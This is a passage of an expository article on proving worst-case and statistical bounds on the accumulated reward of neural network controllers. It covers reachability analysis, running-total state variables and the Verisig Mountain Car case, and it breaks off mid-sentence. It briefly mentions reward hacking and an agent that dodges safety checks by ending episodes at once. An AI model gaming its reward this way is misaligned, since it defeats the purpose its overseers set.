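# Verifying learned controllers against bounds on accumulated reward

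## What does it mean to verify a learned controller against a reward bound?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the controller to maximize the total reward. Formal verification proves that a system has a stated property in every case that a mathematical model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody ran. Verifying a learned controller against a reward bound means proving a statement such as "from every permitted starting position, this controller collects a total reward of at least 90". People who train controllers routinely look at such totals, but they average them over test runs. Most verification tools determine which states a system can reach, and it is not obvious how to represent a total reward as a state.

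### The closed loop and its return

The object of study is a learning-enabled control system. It consists of a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and a controller that somebody trained, here usually a neural network. The two form a closed loop: the network receives the state of the plant (say, the position and velocity of a car) and computes a command (an acceleration), and the command changes the state that the network receives next. This happens at fixed intervals, the sampling period. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of the loop as

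$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \delta\,\bigl(F(x_t) + B\,u(x_t) + \varepsilon_t\bigr)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\delta$ the length of the time step, $F$ the plant's own motion, $u(x_t)$ the network's command, $B$ a matrix that converts commands into changes of state, and $\varepsilon_t$ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. Nobody needs to know how likely each gust is, as long as some known set contains all of them. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, adds sensor noise on the same terms, so that the network may act on a slightly wrong measurement.

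The return is the total reward over an episode, one run from start to finish. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, define it with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$ every reward counts in full, so three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A cost is a reward with its sign changed, so "return of at least −5" and "total fuel of at most 5" can be the same claim.

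One reason to verify a reward bound, even after proving that the system never enters a dangerous region, is that a useless controller can pass the safety test. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL*, a method for acceptance-testing controllers from outside vendors, that an agent can avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately. Requiring the system to reach a goal partly solves this problem. Akinwande and colleagues define a system as safe only if every trajectory enters a goal set within the horizon (the number of steps under study) and avoids the unsafe states throughout. But two drones can reach the same landing pad at the same speed even if one has burned twice as much fuel, and their position and velocity at the pad do not show the difference.

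Fuel use, time to goal and accumulated tracking error are all sums over time. Some of these sums have rough substitutes among ordinary state properties. A deadline can stand in for time to goal, and a limit on the largest deviation can stand in for tracking error. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit of the second kind, showing that a quadrotor under neural network control stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path. This limits the error at each moment but not the total, so a quadrotor that flies 0.3 metres off course the whole way satisfies it as well as one that strays that far once. Fuel use has no such substitute unless the model includes a variable that tracks fuel.

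### Pushing a set of states forward

The initial set, the set of starting states that a claim is about, usually has infinitely many members, so no finite number of simulations can cover it. Reachability analysis works on the whole set at once. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time. If a car leaves a line at between 1 and 2 metres a second and keeps its speed, its reachable set after three seconds is the stretch from 3 to 6 metres past the line. Everett defines reachable sets recursively, where each set is the result of applying the closed loop to every state in the previous one. Computing the exact set is intractable for a neural network and a nonlinear plant, so tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that certainly contains the true one. For the car, this could be the stretch from 2.5 to 7 metres.

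A small invented example shows one step. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, initially between 1 and 2. The network has a single neuron and issues the command $u = -2\max(0, x)$. The plant moves by $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(u_t + \varepsilon_t)$, where the disturbance $\varepsilon_t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The tool first passes the interval for $x$ through the network, which gives a command between −4 and −2. It then combines the extremes of state, command and disturbance in the plant equation, which bounds the next state between 1 + 0.1(−4 − 0.5) = 0.55 and 2 + 0.1(−2 + 0.5) = 1.85. This interval becomes the starting set for the following step, and the tool repeats the procedure.

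The true range after one step is narrower, from 0.75 to 1.65. The calculation overestimated it by pairing the start at 1 with the command −4, which the network issues only at 2. More refined tools keep some of the link between state and command. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that encloses each operation between two straight lines and carries those lines through the network and plant together. Here it would recover the exact range. Another option is to simplify the controller. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), the controller issues one fixed command for all states in a box, so there is no need to estimate the network's output. Repeated steps from box to box still give a set that contains every reachable state.

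Suppose the property is "$x$ stays below 2 after one step". The computed range stops at 1.85 and contains the true range, so the property is verified without finding the true range. A method whose computed range always contains the true range is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as verified is true of the model. Now suppose the property is "$x$ stays above 0.7". This is also true, but the computed range extends down to 0.55, and the tool cannot determine from that range alone whether any real trajectory reaches values between 0.55 and 0.7. It returns "unknown", as it would if the property were false and no violation had been found. Li and colleagues' tool can also return "falsified", which requires a concrete violating input. Before returning an inconclusive result, the tool splits the starting set into smaller pieces and tries each of them again until its time runs out.

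The same reasoning applies to reward bounds. If a sound tool proves that no starting state yields a return below 70, then 70 is a lower bound. The result leaves open whether 90 is also a lower bound, because the true worst-case return could be 71 or 95.

Many plants do not follow a single smooth law, and the usual model for them is a hybrid automaton. It has one or more modes, each with its own continuous dynamics, and jumps that can switch modes and reset variables. In Ivanov and colleagues' definition, each jump has a guard, the condition that permits it, and a reset. A bouncing ball needs only one mode, in which it moves under gravity. The guard is that its height is zero, and the reset reverses its velocity. A sampled controller also fits this model. A clock runs for one sampling period, then a jump updates the command and resets the clock to zero.

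### Four claims about return

"This controller gets at least 90" can mean four different things, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

Usually it means that the controller's average return over some test episodes was at least 90. The customary standard for the benchmark task Mountain Car is such an average over 100 trials. The log of the runs is enough to establish the average, but the average alone implies nothing about untested starting points. Similarly, Everett notes that sampled trajectories can miss states the system can reach.

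A bound for every start is a claim about the worst case:

$$G(x_0) \ge 90 \quad \text{for every } x_0 \text{ in the initial set}$$

and, if there are disturbances, for every permitted sequence of them. When the initial set is infinite, only a proof supports this. The proof may come from reachability analysis or from a certificate, a function of the state whose step-by-step conditions imply the bound. Either way somebody must have a model of the plant and know how the controller computes its commands. One start with a return of 89 refutes the claim, however good the average.

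A bound on the expected return concerns the mean over everything random, which may include the start, the wind and the sensor noise, each now with a probability distribution. A test average estimates this mean, but some allowance for luck has to come off before it becomes a bound. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies when the episodes are independent and every return lies in a known range from $a$ to $b$. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the true mean $\mu$ and the average $\hat\mu$ over $N$ episodes satisfy

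$$\mu \;\ge\; \hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

If returns lie between 0 and 100 and average 92 over 100 episodes, the allowance at 90 per cent confidence is 10.7 points, so the test certifies an expected return of at least 81.3. Certifying 90 with the same average would take about 2,900 episodes.

The remaining claim limits the probability of a low return, for instance "at most 5 per cent of episodes end below 90". Only the number of bad episodes matters, not the size of each shortfall. GS and colleagues use that number to compute an upper limit on the failure probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for any number of independent episodes. If none of $N$ episodes fails, the limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is $1-\alpha^{1/N}$. So 45 episodes without a failure are enough to establish a 5 per cent limit at 90 per cent confidence, but if one fails, 77 episodes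 are needed. In their work an episode fails when it misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, but the method works equally well if failure is defined as a return below 90.

The bound for every start is the strongest of these claims. If it holds under all permitted disturbances, then the expected return is at least 90 and the probability of a lower return is zero, whatever the distribution over those starts and disturbances. The two probabilistic claims do not imply each other. A controller that returns 95 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −400 in the other has an expected return of 90.05 despite the one bad failure. Conversely, a 1 per cent chance of a low return does not guarantee any minimum expected return unless there is a limit on how low a return can go.

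The most useful claim to verify depends on how the controller will be used. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for bounding the mean when a policy runs repeatedly and rare failures can be fixed, because a worst-case bound on single episodes can be too conservative, while a persistently low average is unacceptable. Everett's example of robots that explore oceans or other planets supports a worst-case bound instead, because an expensive experiment that happens only once doesn't benefit from averaging. The choice also depends on access to the controller. The statistical bounds require only that someone can run it many times, and GS and colleagues designed theirs for buyers who never see the network's weights. However, these bounds hold for the distribution of starting states and noise that the testers sampled, and may fail for another.

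### Reward bounds in the surveys of the field

Research on verifying learned controllers has mostly dealt with claims about states and actions. In 2023, Landers and Doryab described the typical properties as safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). They added that the techniques are not inherently limited to these two.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) is similar. It sorts properties into safety (such as avoiding collisions), robustness (such as withstanding sensor noise) and reachability (such as completing a task), and does not cover bounds on return. The reward function and discount factor appear only in the standard definition of a decision process, not in any of the six verification problems the survey formalises. Those problems are all variants of determining whether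 or where a policy can produce a forbidden output or a trajectory that violates a logical formula.

Their account of the tools suggests part of the reason. They distinguish step-wise methods, which examine a single decision of the network, from multi-step methods, which follow the control loop. A bound on an episode's return generally needs a multi-step method, but only three of the tools they compare are multi-step. One deals with stability, one with safety monitoring during operation, and one with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else does. Their experiments, which include tools from an international verification competition, test networks outside the loop. They call the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge.

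*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes verification as proving that a controller satisfies a specification from all initial states in some set, and a reward bound for every start has the same form. However, its specifications are temporal logic formulas, and its chapter on verification doesn't cover bounds on return. That chapter describes Verisig's translation of neural networks into hybrid automata but omits the reward property that Ivanov and colleagues checked with Verisig. The absence of such bounds from the surveys is therefore not evidence that nobody has proved one.

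Manganaris and colleagues present formal specifications partly as a remedy for reward functions, which can lead to reward hacking, where a policy scores well by unintended means. This is a fair concern about whether a reward measures the right thing, but hardly an objection to proving a bound on return when the return measures, say, fuel use. Such a bound can also be written as a formal specification if the return is part of the state. Signal temporal logic, one of the languages they describe, builds its formulas from conditions of the form "this function of the state is at least $c$", and "the return is at least 90" would then be such a condition.

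## How does accumulated reward become a state variable?

To turn the return into part of the state, add a running total. The new variable, $z$, starts at zero and changes by the amount of each reward as the controller earns it:

$$z_0 = 0, \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k + r(x_k, u_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command and $r$ the reward for that step. Adding $z$ to the original closed loop gives the augmented system, whose state is the pair $(x, z)$. At the end of the episode $z$ equals the return, so "the return is at least 90" becomes "no reachable final state has $z$ below 90". A tool that can bound a car's position after 50 steps can also bound $z$ after 50 steps, because both variables change by a known rule.

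For example, a controller might halve the distance $x$ to a target at every step, so $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$, from a starting distance between 1 and 2. Each step has a cost of $x_k^2$. Because $z$ holds accumulated cost here rather than reward, the useful claim is an upper bound, such as a total cost of at most 6 over three steps.

| Step $k$ | Distance $x_k$ | Cost of this step | Total so far, $z_k$ |
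|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.0625 to 0.25 | 1.25 to 5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | | 1.3125 to 5.25 |

After three steps $z$ lies in [1.3125, 5.25], so the claim holds for every start. An upper bound of 5 would be false, because starting at 2 gives $z$ = 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25. Adding the intervals gives the exact range here only because the same start adds the most to $z$ at every step.

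### Why the final value of z is enough

Take one starting state and, if there are disturbances, one permitted sequence of them. Together they determine a whole run. Write $r_i$ for the reward at step $i$ of that run. The claim to prove is that at every step $k$

$$z_k = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}$$

At $k = 0$ the sum has no terms and $z_0 = 0$, so the claim holds. If it holds at step $k$, then $z_{k+1} = z_k + r_k = r_0 + \dots + r_k$, which is the claim for step $k+1$. By induction it holds at the last step $N$, so $z_N$ is the return of the run.

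This covers one run at a time. To cover all of them, note that the rule for $z$ introduces no new choices and that $z$ does not appear in the equation for $x$. Each run of the original system therefore corresponds to exactly one run of the augmented system, and the reachable final values of $z$ are exactly the possible returns. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\text{every return lies in } [a,b] \iff \text{every reachable } z_N \text{ lies in } [a,b]$$

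The equivalence requires the exact reachable set. With an over-approximation, as for any other state variable, a computed range for $z$ inside $[a,b]$ still proves the bound, but a range that extends outside $[a,b]$ does not show whether the bound holds. If a coarser calculation had given 1.2 to 6.3 in the example above, the tool could not have confirmed "at most 6", although it is true.

Existing tools need little or no modification to treat accumulated reward as a state variable. Li and colleagues represent one step of the closed loop as a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations that computes the next state from the current one. To bound a return, the user adds an input $z$, the reward accumulated so far, and an output $z + r(x, \pi(x))$, where $\pi$ is the network. Their software must support every operation in $r$.

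### Continuous time and jumps

In continuous time the reward is a rate, and $z$ is its integral:

$$\dot z(t) = r(x(t), u(t)), \quad z(0) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z(T) = \int_0^T r(x(t), u(t))\,dt$$

Liberzon uses the same construction for costs in his textbook on the calculus of variations and optimal control. He notes that the extra variable can start at any value, since changing that value only shifts the result by a constant. The augmented system also has well-defined solutions whenever the cost rate is as smooth as the plant's dynamics. For a reward that changes abruptly, such as a bonus rate that applies only inside a target zone, it is usually easier to model the zone as a separate mode.

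A hybrid automaton can track accumulated reward in a state variable $z$, because $z$ can have a different rate in each mode and each jump can change it by a fixed amount. The clearest published version uses timed automata, which are hybrid automata whose only continuous variables are clocks. In *Minimum-Cost Reachability for Priced Timed Automata*, Behrmann, Fehnker and colleagues (2001) attach a price per unit of time to every mode and a one-off price to every jump. In one of their examples, time in the starting mode costs 3 per unit, the jump to the middle mode costs 5, time there costs 1 per unit, and the jump to the final mode costs 1. A run that waits 1.5 units at the start and then makes both jumps immediately costs 4.5 + 5 + 1 = 10.5. A reward variable reproduces this with $\dot z = 3$ in the starting mode, $\dot z = 1$ in the middle mode, and the resets $z := z + 5$ on the first jump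 and $z := z + 1$ on the second.

In the Mountain Car benchmark, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the version Ivanov and colleagues used, each command $u$ subtracts $0.1u^2$ from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. One way to model this is to apply $z := z - 0.1u^2$ each time the controller issues a command and $z := z + 100$ on the jump into a goal mode. In the goal mode, $\dot z = 0$ and no further jump changes $z$, so $z$ keeps the episode's return. If the controller could still issue commands there, the model would keep subtracting penalties after the episode had ended.

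The units in such a model are easy to get wrong. The penalty of $0.1u^2$ is an amount per step, so if someone enters it as a rate in a model with a sampling period of 0.1 seconds, $z$ will accumulate only a tenth of the intended penalty. Modes that exist only for computation can also cause errors. Ivanov and colleagues turn each hidden layer of the network into a mode that lasts one unit of artificial time, during which the plant's state must stay constant. A reward variable must stay constant too, or it would accumulate reward for time that never passes in the real system.

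### Episodes that never end

So far every run has had the same last step. When episodes can end at different times, "every episode returns at least $\theta$" means that every run ends by the horizon and that none ends with $z$ below $\theta$. If $z$ stops changing once an episode ends, we can verify both conditions by checking that every state reachable at the horizon is in an ended mode and has $z \ge \theta$.

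Without the termination condition, a car that rocks in the valley forever would pass, because it never ends an episode with a return below 90.

Schröer and Katoen (2026), in *Highly Incremental*, describe the same problem in the analysis of programs that make random choices. If a program counts the passes through a loop in a variable, and the analysis reads that variable only when the loop finishes, then a loop that never finishes is assigned a running time of zero. The method is sound for programs that finish with probability 1, but no algorithm can decide in general which programs do. Schröer and Katoen therefore add up the reward as it arises, so an endless loop has an infinite running time. Similarly, under Liberzon's convention, a trajectory that never reaches its target has infinite (or undefined) cost.

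Checking $z$ throughout the run can also make the termination condition unnecessary when all rewards have the same sign. If costs are never negative and $z$ provably never exceeds 6, then the total cost of a run is at most 6, whether or not the run ends. If rewards are never negative, a total that has reached 90 cannot fall back below it. Neither shortcut gives a lower bound of 90 for Mountain Car, because the total can only fall before the car receives the bonus, so the proof has to show that the car receives it.

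Many benchmarks also impose a time limit. Ivanov and colleagues report that Mountain Car training episodes stop after 1,000 steps if the car has not reached the goal. If the definition of the return includes that limit, every episode ends by step 1,000, so the termination condition always holds. A car that never reaches the goal ends with a total of zero or less, which violates the threshold condition, as it should. But the analysis may have to follow the system for all 1,000 steps unless it can show that every run ends sooner.

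### Discounting

A discounted return needs a weight that shrinks by the discount factor $\gamma$ at each step:

$$w_0 = 1, \qquad w_{k+1} = \gamma w_k, \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k + w_k\, r(x_k, u_k)$$

Schröer and Katoen do the equivalent with a step counter $\tau$, multiplying each reward by $\gamma^\tau$. This weight adds no uncertainty as long as all runs have taken the same number of steps, because at step $k$ it is exactly $\gamma^k$.

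Another option is to track how much of a budget remains. Let $r_k$ now stand for a cost and let $B$ be the most that a run may spend in discounted terms. Then

$$b_0 = B, \qquad b_{k+1} = \frac{b_k - r_k}{\gamma}$$

By a similar induction, $b_k = \gamma^{-k}\bigl(B - \sum_{i<k}\gamma^i r_i\bigr)$, so the discounted cost over $N$ steps is at most $B$ exactly when $b_N \ge 0$. In the halving-distance example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 6 and a start at 2, the costs are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the budget goes from 6 to 2.22, 1.36 and then 1.23. The final budget is positive because the discounted cost, 5.10, is below 6. For a lower bound $\theta$ on a reward, the budget starts at $\theta$ and must finish at or below zero.

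The budget's update rule is the same at every step and uses neither a weight nor a clock. This helps when the argument concerns pairs $(x, b)$ at any time rather than at a particular step. However, dividing by $\gamma$ magnifies every earlier error by $1/\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an interval for $b$ that is 0.1 wide becomes about 15 wide after 500 steps, even if every cost in between is exact. The true distance between $b$ and zero grows by the same factor, so magnification alone does not reverse the final verdict. But it makes it hard to keep $b$ within any fixed range, which a proof about all future steps would typically require.

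Reinforcement learning often defines the return as an infinite discounted sum, whereas reachability analysis usually stops after finitely many steps. If no single reward exceeds $R$ in size, the part of the sum from step $T$ onwards is at most

$$\gamma^T R + \gamma^{T+1} R + \dots = \frac{\gamma^T R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the largest possible return is 100. Stopping at $T = 500$ leaves out at most about 0.66, and stopping at $T = 917$ or later leaves out less than 0.01. A proof that the first 917 steps return at least 90.01 therefore establishes an infinite-horizon return of at least 90. If rewards are never negative, proving 90 for those steps is enough, because later rewards can't lower the return.

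### Peaks, averages and several rewards

Replacing addition with a maximum makes the extra variable record the largest cost so far instead of the sum: $z_{k+1} = \max(z_k, c(x_k, u_k))$, with $z_0$ at or below the smallest possible cost. A limit on the peak alone, such as the 0.32-metre limit on the quadrotor's deviation, does not need this variable, because a tool can check the deviation at each moment. The variable is useful when a claim links the peak to something else, such as "any run that strays more than 0.3 metres still arrives within 20 seconds".

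Average reward over a fixed number of steps is the return divided by that number. If episodes vary in length, a variable can accumulate the surplus over the target average $\theta$ instead:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + r(x_k, u_k) - \theta, \qquad y_0 = 0$$

An episode's average is at least $\theta$ exactly when $y$ is not negative at the end.

The long-run average is harder. Schröer and Katoen express it by adding up the rewards to step $N$, dividing by $N$ and taking the limit as $N$ grows without end. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) favours it over the total reward as a measure of performance when the horizon is unknown or varies. A bound on the first few hundred values of $z$ does not determine this average. For example, a system that loses 1,000 at its first step and earns 1 at every later step has a negative total for the first thousand steps but a long-run average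 of 1.

A finite analysis can still prove a long-run bound if the system keeps returning to a known set of states. Suppose that from every state in some set $S$, the system is back in $S$ after exactly $m$ steps and has collected a total reward of at least $m\theta$ on the way. The same argument applies from each new state, so the long-run average reward is at least $\theta$ as long as individual rewards are bounded. An ordinary reachability tool can check both the return to $S$ and the reward collected, because both are conditions on the augmented system's state after $m$ steps.

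Several rewards require several variables, such as one for fuel and one for time. If only a fixed weighted sum matters, one variable for the sum is enough. Separate variables allow claims about trade-offs, such as "every run that takes longer than 20 seconds uses less than 3 litres". Schröer and Katoen also describe variables that count events. A reward of 1 for every visit to a region counts the visits, and a flag that records whether a visit has happened restricts the reward to the first one. A goal bonus needs such a flag when the episode continues after the system reaches the goal, since the model would otherwise add the bonus repeatedly.

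### When the system's behaviour depends on z

In all of these constructions, $z$ depends on the state but does not affect it. In program verification, a variable that helps with a proof but has no effect on what the program does is called a ghost variable. Adding $z$ therefore cannot invalidate an earlier safety proof, because the reachable positions and velocities remain the same. A tool can compute the reachable states first and the totals afterwards, but the result may not show which totals belong to which states.

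For exact analysis the one-way dependence matters a great deal. Behrmann and colleagues note that a priced timed automaton is a special case of a wider class of hybrid automata for which comparable questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them in every case. The minimum cost of reaching a target is nevertheless computable for priced timed automata. Their intuitive explanation is that the cost variable does not influence the automaton's behaviour. (The problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *On Nonlinear Prices in Timed Automata* (2016), so computable does not mean cheap.)

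Some systems react to their accumulated reward or cost. A drone may land once it has used a certain amount of energy, a simulator may abort an episode when its accumulated reward falls below −200, and a designer may feed the remaining budget to the network as an input. The equation $z_k = r_0 + \dots + r_{k-1}$ still holds in these cases, but $z$ is now part of the plant or controller, so a model that omits it describes a different system.

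In the halving example, let the cost be charge drawn from a battery, and suppose the motor stops once the total reaches 4.5, after which $x$ stays constant. A run that starts at 2 has used 5 units after two steps, so it stays at 0.5 on the third step instead of moving to 0.25. Only starts above about 1.9 drain the battery this early. A tool that stores separate ranges for the two variables has $x_2$ between 0.25 and 0.5 and $z_2$ between 1.25 and 5. Because it doesn't record which distances go with a drained battery, it must allow for a stopped motor at any of them. Its range for $x_3$ is therefore 0.125 to 0.5, even though no run is between 0.24 and 0.47 at that point. Imprecision in the total has made the position range imprecise as well, which could also cause a safety proof to fail.

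In other problems, actions depend on accumulated reward by design. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) constructs a decision process in which, up to a threshold, each state pairs an original state with the reward accumulated so far. A policy for the new process can take different actions in the same original state, depending on how much reward it has collected.

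### Where the construction comes from

The idea is much older than reinforcement learning. The calculus of variations, from which optimal control grew, distinguishes three problems by the cost to be minimised. The cost is an integral along the path in a Lagrange problem, depends only on where and when the path ends in a Mayer problem, and includes both kinds in a Bolza problem. Bliss and Schoenberg (1932), in *On the Derivation of Necessary Conditions for the Problem of Bolza*, trace the last to Oskar Bolza's *Über den "Anormalen Fall" beim Lagrangeschen und Mayerschen Problem mit gemischten Bedingungen* (1913).

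Bliss and Schoenberg observe that a Bolza problem with a zero integrand is a Mayer problem. They also add variables to reduce a rival formulation by Morse and Myers to Bolza's. Those variables have derivative zero, so they do not accumulate anything, but enlarging the state to change a problem's form was an accepted technique by 1932.

Adding the reward variable converts a Lagrange problem into a Mayer problem, because the integral becomes the variable's final value. The reverse conversion also works, because a terminal cost equals its initial value plus the integral of its rate of change along the path. For both conversions, Liberzon cites a 1966 book that he describes as the first textbook on optimal control. He also uses the extra state to prove the maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal control must satisfy, which Pontryagin's school developed in the late 1950s. The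 proof begins by appending the accumulated cost to the state, so the rest of the argument concerns only where trajectories end.

Verification researchers began studying accumulated cost in scheduling and real-time systems. In *Optimal Paths in Weighted Timed Automata*, Alur, La Torre and Pappas (2001) credit a 1993 paper with solving a problem very close to checking a reward bound, which is to decide whether a system can get from one state to another at a cost within a given interval. Alur's group and Behrmann's group then independently solved the problem of finding the lowest cost when both modes and jumps have prices. In one example from Alur's group, two aircraft ask to land on the same runway. A waiting aircraft and an idle runway each cost money per unit of time, and an aircraft can pay a fixed price for a manoeuvre that changes the rate it pays for waiting.

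These papers look for the run with the lowest total price, as a scheduler would. If the prices represent rewards, a verifier can use the same calculation to find the worst-case return. There may not be a run that attains this minimum exactly. In Behrmann and colleagues' three-mode example the minimum is 7, but one jump requires a clock to be strictly greater than 1, so every run's total is slightly above 7. The best possible lower bound on the return is still "at least 7".

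The algorithms do not apply to most learned controllers. Clocks in a timed automaton all advance at the same constant speed, and the prices are non-negative integers. A car on a hill has nonlinear dynamics, a neural network controller, and a reward with terms like $-0.1u^2$. The reward variable is still correct for such a system, but a tool generally has to approximate its range.

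## What has been proved about the reward of a neural network controller?

The Mountain Car study by Ivanov and colleagues, the developers of Verisig, was the early demonstration that a tool can prove a return bound for a neural network controller. They proved that, from 95 per cent of the permitted starting positions, a car controlled by a small network climbs its hill with a return of at least 90. Among the remaining positions they found one with a return of 88. Most of the proved bound follows from a limit on how long the car takes, and tracking the control effort made a difference for only a tenth of the starting positions.

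### The car and its controller

The car moves in discrete steps. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ change by

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.0015\,u_k - 0.0025\cos(3p_k)$$

where the command $u_k$, between −1 and 1, sets the engine's thrust and the cosine term is gravity. The bottom of the valley is at about $p = -0.52$. Every run starts near it, at rest, from a position between −0.6 and −0.4. A car at −0.5 that receives the command −0.8, for example, has a velocity of about −0.0014 after one step and has lost 0.064 points of reward.

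Full thrust changes the velocity by 0.0015 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. Between positions of about −0.31 and 0.31, gravity is stronger than full thrust, so the car has to rock back and forth. The model keeps the velocity within ±0.07 and the position between −1.2 and 0.6. When the car reaches one of these limits, the hybrid automaton switches to another mode.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the controller in OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of benchmark tasks, with an actor–critic method. One network (the critic) learns to predict reward while another (the actor) learns which commands to issue, and only the actor drives the car after training. Their actor has only 337 adjustable numbers. It takes in the car's position and velocity, passes them through two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and outputs one command. The hidden neurons apply the sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$,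 an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The output neuron applies tanh, a similar function that keeps the command between −1 and 1.

The training also took verification into account. In *Demo*, a short paper on using the tool, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) report that they kept the norm of the sigmoid weights below 1, because larger weights would have made the computed sets grow faster. The results may therefore be better than the same method would achieve on a network trained for reward alone.

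### Translating the network

Tools for hybrid automata follow differential equations, so Ivanov and colleagues rewrote the network as a set of differential equations. The slope of the sigmoid depends only on its current value: $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. For a neuron with weighted input $x$, let $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$, where $t$ is an artificial time. Then

$$\dot g = x\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(x)$$

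and a tool that follows this equation from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ obtains the neuron's output. With $x = 2$, $g$ starts at 0.5, passes 0.73 halfway and ends at 0.88. If the tool knows only that $x$ is between 1 and 2, the same procedure gives a range of outputs, from 0.73 to 0.88.

A hidden layer of 16 neurons becomes one mode with 32 variables, 16 for the outputs and 16 for the weighted inputs. At $t = 1$ a jump computes the weighted inputs of the next layer, resets the outputs to 0.5 and restarts the artificial clock. A tanh neuron works almost the same way, with $\dot g = x(1-g^2)$ and a starting value of 0. A final jump passes the command to the car. The translation is exact, so any overestimate comes from the tool that analyses the automaton.

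Ivanov and colleagues used Flow*, an existing tool for nonlinear hybrid automata, for that analysis. Flow* encloses the reachable states in Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. Flow* supports a cosine in a differential equation but not in a jump, so they gave the car's gravity term its own mode, which could add some error.

The user specifies the property in Flow* as a list of unsafe modes and states. With a reward variable $z$ in the model, one entry would be "in the goal mode with $z$ below 90".

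### Thirteen sets of starting positions

Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 subsets and analysed each one separately. Twelve analyses succeeded, and together they took about three hours. The third column below is calculated from the published step limits, and the other columns come from the study.

| Starting positions | Steps to the goal, at most | Return that the step limit alone implies | Return verified | Time (seconds) |
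|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 to −0.40 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 1,336 |
| −0.415 to −0.41 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 1,424 |
| −0.42 to −0.415 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 812 |
| −0.43 to −0.42 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 852 |
| −0.45 to −0.43 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 886 |
| −0.48 to −0.45 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 744 |
| −0.50 to −0.48 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 465 |
| −0.53 to −0.50 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 694 |
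| −0.55 to −0.53 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 670 |
| −0.57 to −0.55 | 100 | 90 | at least 90 | 763 |
| −0.58 to −0.57 | 109 | 89.1 | at least 90 | 793 |
| −0.59 to −0.58 | 112 | 88.8 | at least 90 | 1,307 |
| −0.60 to −0.59 | none | none | not verified | not given |

Dividing the set was necessary because the network's commands vary widely with the starting position, from a hard push to the left at the leftmost positions to a gentle one further right. A set that contains both kinds of start must cover a wide range of commands, which leads to a wide range of velocities and then of positions, until the computed set is too large to prove anything. For starting positions between −0.50 and −0.48, the computed set stayed small until the car had climbed the left slope and was speeding downhill. It then grew, but remained small enough for the proof to succeed.

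The tool also has to follow two cases when some runs from a subset hit the car's left boundary, at −1.2, and others do not. This branching slowed the analyses near either end of the starting range. Smaller subsets can avoid some of it, but each one needs its own analysis. The right size is hard to predict, so the user has to find it by trial and error, which Ivanov and colleagues describe as the most laborious part of using Verisig. Their final subsets were between 0.005 and 0.03 wide.

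No tool could have verified a bound of 90 for the whole of the last subset, because a car starting at exactly −0.6 gets a return of 88. Ivanov and colleagues found this counterexample after the analysis failed on the subset. The failure alone did not show that the bound was false. It is unclear how much of the subset falls below 90, and a narrower subset next to −0.59 might have passed.

They suggest retraining the network with more episodes from this region, because it probably had too few the first time. This explanation is a guess. The bound holds on the equally wide subset from −0.41 to −0.40, which had no larger share of the episodes if training drew its starting positions uniformly, as the benchmark does.

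The missing 5 per cent also lowers the average return that the proof guarantees. If starting positions are uniformly random, at most 5 per cent of episodes return less than 90, but the proof sets no minimum for those episodes. Assuming that every episode stops after 1,000 steps, as in training, the lowest possible return is −100, so the proof guarantees an average of only 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−100) = 80.5. The true average is probably far higher, given the 88 at −0.6, but the proof does not show that it meets the benchmark's usual standard of 90. The proof also covers only cars that start exactly at rest.

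### How much of the bound is a deadline

Since every command is between −1 and 1, no step costs more than 0.1 points. A car that reaches the goal within $N$ steps therefore has a return of

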